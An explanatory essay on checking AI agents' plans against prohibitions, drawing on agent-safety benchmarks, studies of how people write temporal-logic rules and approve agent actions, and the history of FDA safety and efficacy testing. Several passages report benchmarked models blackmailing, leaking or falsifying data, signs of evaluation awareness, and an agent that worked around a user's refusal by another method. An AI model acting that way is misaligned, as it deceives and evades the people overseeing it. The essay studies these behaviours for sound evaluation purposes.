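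In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern across developers, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two knowledge exams. Exam scores had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks, where +1 would mean identical rankings. Their rank correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so models with higher exam scores tended to behave worse. The sample is small and the models are now old. A small sample had already misled Wang and colleagues once, when an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18 models.

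A weak model can also look safe because it is incapable of the harm. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and gives higher safety scores to those that complete less of them. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, but came second to last on the harder exam. The safety score doesn't show whether it refused more often than the others or tried and failed.

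Developers have recently reported improvement on both scores, which suggests that more capable agents don't have to cause more harm. In Li and colleagues' test, models of about the same age ranged from 0% to 62.8%, which looks more like a difference in training than in ability. But the manager can't assume that next year's planner will stay within her limits better than this year's just because it is better at migrations.

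### Agents that pass by getting nowhere

A weak agent can appear to follow rules well because it gets little done. WebVoyager, the weakest agent in Levy and colleagues' test, completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without a violation. It therefore broke a rule in only about a fifth of the tasks it completed, compared with about 38% for the three agents together. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to WebVoyager seldom reaching the pages where rules applied.

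The remedy is to calculate the violation rate only over trials in which the planner had a chance to break the rule. Suppose one planner reaches the deletion step in 80 of 100 trials and deletes an uncopied record in 8 of them, while another reaches that step in 10 of 100 trials and deletes an uncopied record in 5. The first broke the rule in 10% of the trials where it had the chance and the second in 50%, even though the second has the lower violation rate over all trials (5% against 8%).

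Few of these tests report how often an agent had the opportunity to do harm. In the customer-service test, 27% of the trials that kept every prohibition failed on something else, and for all 16 systems the most common failure was a wrong or missing action. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be absent because the model declined it, because the model failed to act at all, or because the software never offered it the necessary tool. *Permission Denied* comes a little closer to separating these cases by sorting failed runs by how long they lasted. It labels a run an early stop if it is among the quickest tenth for its task, which would pick out many agents that gave up.

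The same problem affects programs that judge other agents. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

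2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

Wang and colleagues found that labeling every record unsafe scores higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A checker that rejects every plan would therefore score respectably.

### What a clean score can show

Claude Opus 4.7's record in Li and colleagues' test is the cleanest in these experiments, with no violations in 80 runs. Each scenario appears twice with nothing changed but the wording, so Li and colleagues count 40 independent trials, not 80. The 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios that would produce a violation is then

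1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%.

This is a little stricter than the rule of three, which gives 7.5%. OpenAI's 0% for Astra has a similar bound, which depends on how many cases OpenAI ran. With 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Even that bound applies only to scenarios like the ones tested, and small changes to a scenario can greatly change the results. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the agent checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and reports the result. The models falsified or manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the agent was preparing a journal article, but in 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal with nearly the same actions available.

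Passing a task once is also weak evidence that an agent will pass it again. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system in the customer-service test, passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks per round over three rounds, but only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. If every task had been equally hard and each round independent, it would have passed about 63% in all three. The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, and the manager can look at which ones they are.

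A simulated world also contains only the harms its designers built into it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 tests, 34 of which run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions have no real effects. In Levy and colleagues' test, the simulated user approves every request for consent, so the test can show whether an agent asks before deleting a record, but not what it does when the user refuses.

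The agent may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". More runs in the same sandbox wouldn't solve this problem, just as more trials wouldn't solve it for a planner that recognises them.

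## Experiments on whether people can write and read limits correctly

Researchers wrote the rules for the agents in those tests, but the manager has to write her own. A plan can pass a flawless check against a rule that doesn't mean what she intended. Researchers have measured how often people make such mistakes, mostly with rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold at different points in a run.

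The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few symbols to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step". Take a single patient record. Let "delete" be true at any step that deletes the original, and let "copied" become true once a copy has passed the comparison with the original. The hospital's deletion rule is then

G (delete → copied).

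In words, at every step, if the step deletes the record, a copy has already passed the comparison. Somebody in a hurry might write this instead:

F copied

F copied means that a copy passes the comparison at some point, and a careful plan would satisfy both formulas. But a plan that deletes the record at step 5 and copies the empty folder at step 6 also satisfies F copied, because the two empty folders match. Because the wrong formula states a goal instead of a prohibition, a plan that leaves the record alone and never makes a copy fails it.

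### Reading a rule

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell what a specification in signal temporal logic allows. This logic adds measured quantities and time intervals to LTL. The 62 participants, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups, judged specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team had to avoid its opponents and bring the flag home, so every question involved both avoiding harm and succeeding. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

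On average they got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for only one winning plan, when the question was about all the plans the specification permits. The manager could easily make the same mistake by picturing the migration she expects and checking that it fits her rule.

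Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field were about as confident when wrong as when right. Replacing the symbols with English words made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

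The task was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost only 67 cents, so the 45% doesn't predict results in hospitals. But programmers have similar trouble with a more familiar task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged whether a machine-written statement about a function's output was accurate. They judged poorly and were overconfident.

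### Writing a rule

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before could translate between LTL formulas and English. Two of the researchers who ran the study had once heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a colloquium with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the tests, both groups read formulas more accurately than they wrote them. Students mistranslated 23% to 24% of formulas into English, and researchers 15%. When translating English sentences into formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

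The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Without its G, the hospital's rule becomes

delete → copied,

which constrains only the first step. If the plan opens with an inventory, the formula is satisfied, and the planner may delete whatever it likes from step 2 onwards.

People also misread the LTL operator U, or "until". The manager might use it to write her rule as "no deletion until copied". In LTL that formula also requires the copy to happen eventually, so a plan that neither copies nor deletes the record violates it. About half of one group of students, and 9 of 11 in another, overlooked this requirement when they read such formulas, as did two of the researchers. The manager needs the operator logicians call "weak until", which doesn't require the copy to happen.

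She could catch all of these mistakes by trying each formula on a plan that does nothing, which should pass, and a plan that deletes the record at step 5 without copying it, which should fail. F copied and the "until" formula both reject the first plan, and the formula without its G accepts the second. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to a specification, though they didn't test the idea. But examples only expose the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

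### Letting a language model write the formula

The manager could instead write her rule in English and have a language model translate it. The measured success rate depends on how researchers score the translations. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 openly available models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems. With the best of four prompting strategies, 24.9% of the results had valid syntax, but only 8.6% passed a model checker, a program that explores the behaviour a specification describes. With the other three strategies, no results passed the model checker because of technical errors such as missing modules.

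Even a specification that passes such tools can have the wrong meaning. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 mismatched pairs of a program and an English requirement, and a standard verifier passes every program. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, calls such cases "silent failures". In one, a language model treated "unless" as a plain "not".

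A stricter method compares each formula with what the author of the requirement meant. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) did this for 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models got about 89% right at the first attempt. A weak model mixed up the same two ideas as in the hospital's two formulas. Given the requirement that a projector room's blind stay closed for the next five minutes, it wrote that the blind must be closed at some point in those five minutes. The errors that persisted among the strong models mostly involved nested conditions, such as which event starts a time limit.

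### Translating the formula back

Ye and Yin propose turning each formula back into plain English so the user can compare it with what she meant and ask for a correction. With up to ten rounds of this, the four strongest models reached 98.0% to 99.2%, but language models played the user in that experiment. Experts who audited 634 of the accepted formulas found five wrong.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula in 202 of them, including all 40 sessions with one strong model. The study doesn't report any expert check of those formulas, so the acceptance rate shows that people were satisfied, but not that they caught the errors.

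That matters because the whole scheme depends on the reader. Suppose each translation is right with probability p, the manager accepts every right one and a fraction a of the wrong ones, and the model tries again whenever she refuses. The share of accepted formulas that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × a).

With p at 89%, this is 98.8% if she accepts a tenth of the wrong formulas, 94.2% if she accepts half, and 90.4%, hardly better than one attempt, if she accepts 86%. Real models do worse because they often repeat a mistake after a correction. When Ye and Yin made their automatic judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, one small model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, while the share of its formulas that the judge accepted rose to 92.0%.

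A model that has read the requirement "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification, so Amster and colleagues had one model describe the formula in English without seeing the requirement and another compare that description with the requirement. Across the four formal languages they tested, this scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than asking one model to compare requirement and formula directly with the same guidance. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and it almost disappeared with the strongest judge. For Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, the method missed 11.6% of the faulty statements, against 4.1% for the direct comparison, so a manager who fears missed violations more than false alarms might prefer the direct comparison.

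Voting among several models has the same weakness as adding similar critics to Drexler's scheme. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that different models tend to make the same translation errors.

### Approving one action at a time

Instead of using formal rules, many AI agents ask the user's permission before each risky action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

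To measure carefulness directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems blocked 89% of the same commands.

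These figures come from a company explaining why it was making that classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code. They still suggest that the manager could miss dangerous steps if she approved the 40 steps one by one. If three steps were dangerous and she had a 13.6% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, all three would get through about 64% of the time.

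Other reviewers did better in a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where people who approved actions as they came up let through 40.3% of those that exceeded the agent's task. Another group wrote their own permission rules beforehand, which is closer to the hospital's approach. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. The rule-writing group had only 16 people, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a limit works better because someone set it in advance.

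One problem is that a request for approval may not show the user what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but, like the hospital's "run the attached script", doesn't show what the script will do.

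Refusing an action may not settle much either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

People seem to check whole plans more carefully than single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single requests. This favours having the manager approve the 40 steps together and leaving the spending cap to the payment system. But Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection, and many users may have rejected a plan because it was a poor way to do the job, not because it was dangerous.

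### Are prohibitions easier to state than goals?

None of these studies shows that people state prohibitions more reliably than goals. Siu and colleagues asked about harm and success in the same question and didn't report them separately. The people who wrote permission rules didn't write goals for comparison. Greenman and colleagues had participants write formulas for five sentences, including a plain prohibition ("The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row"), but they counted errors by type, not by sentence.

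Their results give some reason for doubt, because a prohibition nearly always needs an "always", which people left out more often than anything else. All five sentences needed an "always", though, so the results don't show that prohibitions are harder. But some limits are much simpler than anything in these experiments. "At most $200,000" has no nested conditions, and the manager's main difficulty is deciding which costs count.

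People also discover mistakes in goals and limits differently. If the hospital states its goal badly, doctors will complain on Monday that their scans are missing, but if it leaves "always" out of the deletion rule, nobody will notice until a plan deletes an uncopied record. To compare the two kinds of statement directly, researchers could ask the same people to write matched pairs, such as "never delete an uncopied record" and "eventually copy every record", and score each kind separately.

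## The drug record: safety tested with and without efficacy

American drug law provides a kind of natural experiment in checking only for harm, on a much larger scale than any of those experiments. From 1938 to 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, but not that it worked. Since 1962, companies have had to show both. The comparison between the two periods is imperfect because Congress also changed several other rules in 1962.

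A drug application resembles a plan. A company proposes to sell a drug, and officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether it may. The company knows more about the drug than the officials do and supplies most of the evidence. The officials judge the drug on the assumption that doctors will use it for the disease and at the dose given on the label.

But the hospital will move its records once, while millions of people may take the same drug. Researchers can therefore try a drug on a small group first, and officials can withdraw it if harm appears later. The drug itself doesn't search for gaps in the test either, though its manufacturer might. "Safe" also means something different for drugs. The hospital's manager has three stated limits to check, but drug officials can't work from a complete list, because a new drug may do harm in a way nobody has seen before. Their nearest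 equivalent to a spending cap is a rule about what the bottle contains, such as the drug's strength or purity, which a chemist can check without knowing what the drug does to patients.

### A safety test with a deadline

Before 1938, American drug law was closer to a list of known dangers. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act named eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, and required companies to declare them on the label. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes a 1937 disaster caused by an ingredient that wasn't on the list. A company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It sold the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing it on animals or people, and more than 100 people died from taking it.

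The 1906 law didn't require medicines to be safe. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required a company to show the FDA, with "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", that a new drug was safe when used as labelled. The Act didn't specify the tests. If officials raised no objection within 60 days, which they could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug.

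The most famous application under this system was for thalidomide, a sedative that other companies sold abroad. According to *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking a Mandate for Drug Efficacy*, an FDA poster series on the agency's history, the drug company William S. Merrell applied on 12 September 1960 and could have begun sales about 11 November if the agency had not objected. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist whom the agency had just hired, refused to approve the drug because Merrell had supplied little clinical evidence and, in particular, too little on long-term toxicity. Merrell put heavy pressure on her and her superiors, but she held out. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually appeared around the world.

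Kelsey kept the drug off the American market by asking for evidence the company didn't have, without predicting the birth defects. I think this is the best evidence in the drug record that someone can guard against harm without foreseeing it. She had to treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse, and she had to keep refusing, because each new submission restarted a review period that ended in automatic approval if she didn't act. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required the FDA to make a decision. The hospital's manager can adopt the same rule, so that a plan she hasn't had time to check doesn't start automatically.

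Kelsey's refusal stopped sales but not testing. Merrell had already distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States linked to the drug.

### What the safety test missed

Merrell got another drug, the cholesterol treatment MER/29, past the FDA in the same year. Several hundred thousand people took it before Merrell withdrew it in April 1962, and some developed cataracts or lost their hair. FDA inspectors found that the company had falsified results from its animal tests, and Merrell later pleaded no contest to criminal charges. The officials relied on the company to report its results honestly, so asking for more tests wouldn't have solved this problem. The hospital's manager takes the same risk if she asks the planner to list the side effects of its own plan.

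The case of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, involved no fraud. The FDA first allowed its sale in 1941, and doctors later prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. An estimated five to ten million Americans were exposed, counting mothers and children. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues reported on eight young women with a rare cancer of the vagina. Seven of the women's mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group.

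The cancer affects about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, usually in their teens or twenties. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago published a trial in which about 800 women took DES while pregnant, and those women would have had about 400 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for 20 years, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one case.

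The Chicago trial did show that DES failed to prevent miscarriage, but the law then required only that drugs be safe, so the finding gave the FDA little reason to act. Doctors kept prescribing DES to pregnant women until 1971, nine years after Congress began to require evidence that drugs worked. If the FDA had required that evidence from the start and enforced the rule promptly, it could have protected most of those daughters from a harm that no practical safety test would have found.

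In *Drug Lag*, Henninger writes that the safety-only system "worked without significant incident" until thalidomide. He was an editor at the *Wall Street Journal* and wrote most of its editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s. His claim is hard to reconcile with MER/29 and DES, although doctors didn't discover the DES cancers until after the system had ended.

### When a harmless drug is unsafe

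Before the 1938 Act, an American businessman sold Banbar, a mixture containing milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, as a cure for diabetes. Insulin could already keep diabetics alive, but some of them refused it and took Banbar instead. When the FDA accused the seller of fraud, he produced letters from grateful customers. Junod describes how officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court let him keep selling Banbar because it decided he hadn't meant to defraud anyone.

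Milk sugar would pass nearly any test for poison, much as an empty plan violates no prohibition. Banbar was dangerous because people took it in place of something that worked. Suppose a disease kills 30% of untreated patients and 10% of those who take the standard drug. If patients switch from the standard drug to a new pill that has no effect, their death rate rises from 10% to 30%. If there is no standard drug, the same pill doesn't raise the death rate. To judge whether the pill is safe, an official needs to know whether it works and what patients would otherwise take.

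FDA officials used this argument under the 1938 Act. When a company claimed that its drug treated a deadly disease for which an effective treatment already existed, FDA sometimes required evidence that the new drug worked, reasoning that a worthless drug was unsafe in that situation. Junod reports that officials kept many worthless products for cancer and diabetes off the market in this way. The period from 1938 to 1962 was therefore not a pure test of checking for harm alone, because officials were already checking whether some drugs for the most serious diseases worked.

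The FDA now includes benefit in its definition of safety. Its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) notes that all drugs have adverse effects, so deciding whether a drug is safe means deciding whether its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as labelled. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Henninger gives the example of AZT, which the FDA approved for AIDS in record time although it was highly toxic.

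The hospital's limits differ because they allow no exceptions, however well the migration goes. This makes them easier to check than a limit such as "no unreasonable disruption to the wards", which the manager can't apply until she has judged how much good the migration will do. She hoped to avoid that judgment.

### Reviewing 24 years of approvals

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began the hearings that led to the 1962 law, and at first he was mainly concerned with drug prices. Public anger about thalidomide helped the bill through Congress, though as Henninger points out, thalidomide was a safety problem that the existing rules had caught. The law required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a new drug worked. It also tightened manufacturing standards, required most trial subjects to give informed consent and made companies report adverse events.

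The FDA then had to decide what to do about the drugs it had already let through. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and 30 panels of six experts spent three years on the work. FDA gives the results:

- The panels reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses.
- They rated only 12% of the drugs effective for every use claimed.
- They rated 40% of the uses as less than effective.
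- After further data, hearings and court cases, the FDA judged about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective. It had completed 98% of the work by 1984.

These figures are consistent because each formulation had nearly five approved uses on average. If every use had a 60% chance of a good rating, independently of the others, a drug with five uses would have about an 8% chance of a good rating for all of them. A drug could stay on the market if it worked for just one use, which means far fewer than 88% of the drugs failed completely.

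FDA's page on the review, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, describes the official verdict as a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness. Some of the drugs called "ineffective" may therefore have worked, though nobody had shown it.

The review still isn't finished. The FDA published a final decision on tablets combining oestrogens and androgens on 27 May 2026, but five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines. Companies may keep selling the drugs in those proceedings until they end. The safety-only test let through many drugs with no good evidence of benefit, and the FDA has spent more than 60 years dealing with them. The panels rated effectiveness, so the review doesn't show whether the old drugs harmed more patients than those approved since.

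Doctors would complain about a failed migration by Monday, but they can prescribe a useless drug for decades without noticing, because many patients get better or worse for other reasons. This is one reason drug officials need controlled trials to tell whether a drug works.

### Where drugs fail now

Since 1962 companies have had to show that new drugs are both safe and effective, so we can compare how many fail on each count. In a 2016 study, Thomas Hwang and co-authors followed 640 new drugs that had reached late-stage trials. Of the 344 that failed, 57% did so because they didn't work well enough and 17% because of safety concerns. Most of the others failed for commercial reasons.

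Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, studied the next stage, after a company has finished its trials and applied for approval. They examined the 302 applications for new active ingredients that companies submitted between 2000 and 2012 and that the FDA acted on. The FDA approved half at the first attempt. For the other 151, the researchers recorded the problems the FDA had cited and whether the drug later gained approval.

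| Problem cited at the first attempt | Applications | Still not approved by mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 89 | 61 (69%) |
| Safety | 80 | 43 (54%) |
| Any problem | 151 | 80 (53%) |

The first two rows overlap. Another 23 drugs failed only on manufacturing or labelling, so 41 drugs must have had both an efficacy and a safety problem, 48 only an efficacy problem and 39 only a safety problem. Sacks and colleagues counted 24 drugs as failing on both because the company hadn't established the right dose. A dose high enough to work may be too high to be safe, so officials have to judge safety and efficacy together.

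Companies whose applications had a safety problem were about as likely to win approval eventually as rejected applicants in general. Many safety problems were gaps in the evidence, such as a missing study, which a company could fill. But the FDA never approved any of the 11 drugs that had higher death rates in trials than the comparison treatment. Efficacy problems were usually harder to fix. Twenty drugs beat a placebo but weren't good enough compared with the existing treatment, a milder version of the objection to Banbar.

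Companies abandon many toxic drugs after animal tests, before those drugs enter any of these counts, and trials sized to show a benefit usually miss rare harms. The counts therefore don't show that safety is easier to prove than efficacy.

### What a thousand patients can show

International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a drug intended for long-term use before it is approved, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. *One-Third of New Drugs Have Safety Issues* (Entis, 2017) reports that most trials behind FDA approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

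By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 trial patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, that could mean 6,000 cases. For a harm that takes a year to appear, data from the 100 patients who took the drug that long can rule out only rates above about 3%. Those data cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to appear.

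Entis was reporting on a 2017 study in which Downing and co-authors followed drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Nearly a third of them (71 of 222) had a significant safety problem after approval. In most cases the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, or sent an alert to doctors and patients. Only three drugs left the market. The first problem emerged a median of just over four years after approval, far longer than the trials had lasted. Problems were more common among drugs approved under an accelerated process, though those drugs also tend to treat more serious diseases.

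A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, between 2011 and 2020, and 36 of them (69%) later had a safety action. That share is much higher than Downing's because it includes new entries in the warnings section of the label, which 33 of the drugs had and which Downing and co-authors didn't count. If I count only withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety alerts, at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had a problem. That is lower than Downing's figure, though the FDA has had less time to find problems with the newest drugs.

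*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* summarises an older study, which found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. The study estimated that a drug had a 20% chance over 25 years of getting a boxed warning or leaving the market for safety reasons.

The FDA kept nearly all the drugs on sale and changed the instructions, so these later actions don't mean that a third of approvals were mistakes. Drug approval is partly provisional because officials expect to learn about rare harms from the first few million patients. The hospital can't treat a migration this way, because if step 30 wipes the only copy of an archive, a better warning helps only the next hospital.

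### Finding harm by testing for success

A trial of whether a drug works can also reveal a harm that doctors would otherwise miss. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected them to save lives. Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

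Doctors couldn't have seen this harm by watching their own patients, because people who have had a heart attack often die of heart disease anyway. The researchers compared the drugs with a placebo to measure a benefit, and the comparison showed that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

Europe and the United States have regulated medical devices, such as heart valves and artificial joints, under different rules at the same time. Until the European Union began applying stricter rules in 2021, a company there generally had to show that a high-risk device was safe and performed as intended. In the United States it also had to show that the device was effective for patients. For example, a company selling a laser that burns heart tissue to correct an irregular heartbeat could show in Europe that the laser burned the tissue safely, but in the United States it needed evidence that patients'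 heartbeats improved.

In another 2016 study, Hwang and co-authors followed 309 devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 introduced in Europe first, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) introduced in the United States first. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.2. The study supports the idea that an efficacy test also screens out harm, but it can't separate the effect of that test from the effects of everything else that differed between the two groups.

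Companies may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first. The two systems also differed in who approved devices. In Europe, private firms called notified bodies did this, and the manufacturers paid them. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes one notified body as saying that it worked for the manufacturer and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive. Some of the difference in recalls may therefore come from who did the checking.

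The American rules weren't all strict either. *From Registry to Reality* describes a common route to the American market where a company only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Even the strictest route often relies on indirect measures of benefit, and only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

Europeans did get devices sooner. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 new heart devices approved in Europe. Only seven also had FDA approval, which came three to seven years later. Researchers have struggled to study how earlier access affects safety. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a British study of recalled devices in which investigators asked manufacturers about 192 devices, and only four manufacturers supplied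 the information.

### The cost of the efficacy test

If testing whether drugs work takes longer, patients wait longer for the ones that do. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that this delay made the 1962 law do more harm than good. Henninger reports that, by Peltzman's count, companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after.

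Other economists replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law couldn't explain the whole decline. Some of the missing drugs were probably no loss either. If a third of the earlier drugs were ineffective, as the FDA later judged, about 29 of the 43 worked. That is still well above 16, but the gap falls from 27 drugs a year to 13 even if every later drug worked. (The FDA's figure covers all new drugs from the period, not only the new active ingredients that Peltzman counted, so this is a rough correction.)

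Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried in 1978 to separate the law's effect from the general decline by comparing the United States with Britain. A British government committee reviewed new drugs for safety from 1964, but British law didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On these figures, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, while most of the fall had other causes that affected both countries. The doubling reflects everything that was stricter in the United States, including the new controls on clinical trials, not just the efficacy test.

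Henninger's most striking example is the delay in approving beta blockers, which reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. They reached European patients in 1967 but Americans only in 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered long animal studies. Critics estimated that the drugs would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. If they were right, about 90,000 people died because of the delay, hundreds of times as many as Elixir Sulfanilamide killed. Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide for much the same reason, a lack of long-term evidence. She was right to wait, but waiting on beta blockers probably led to many deaths. A safety check can do great harm when it wrongly blocks something that would have saved lives.

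Officials may not weigh the two errors equally. Henninger quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complaining that Congress had investigated the agency's drug approvals more often than he could count. Patients who die because a drug isn't available rarely know that it would have helped them. The hospital's manager has a weaker version of the same incentive, because her colleagues will blame her for a lost archive but may never learn that she rejected a good plan.

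### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually asked for two well-controlled trials as evidence that a drug worked. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. In early 2026, the FDA's commissioner and another senior official announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), both have since left the agency, and the guidance the FDA published in June doesn't establish the new default.

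The June draft treats a single trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine path to approval. The law firm Arnold & Porter, writing on Mondaq, reads this as making one trial the new default in practice. In its announcement, FDA describes the draft as a clarification of the existing legal standard and notes that it isn't binding. The 90-day comment period ended in September.

A single trial gives weaker protection against useless drugs than two do, especially if few of the drugs companies test work. Suppose one in ten does, and a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, about 90 working ones and 22 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If companies had to run two such trials, 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug would pass both.

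The draft addresses this by warning that the usual 2.5% standard may be too lax for a single trial when a drug was unlikely to work in the first place. It also expects either strong confirmatory evidence from related trials or a highly persuasive main trial, preferably with an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Measuring such an outcome would guard against a case like encainide and flecainide, which did well on an indirect measure.

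Fewer efficacy trials can also mean less safety evidence, because both come from the same patients. If a company runs one trial instead of two, with 500 people taking the drug in each, a clean safety record rules out only harms more common than 6 in 1,000, rather than 3 in 1,000. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that under the draft, a trial large enough to prove effectiveness may not provide enough safety data, and advises companies to plan for safety separately.

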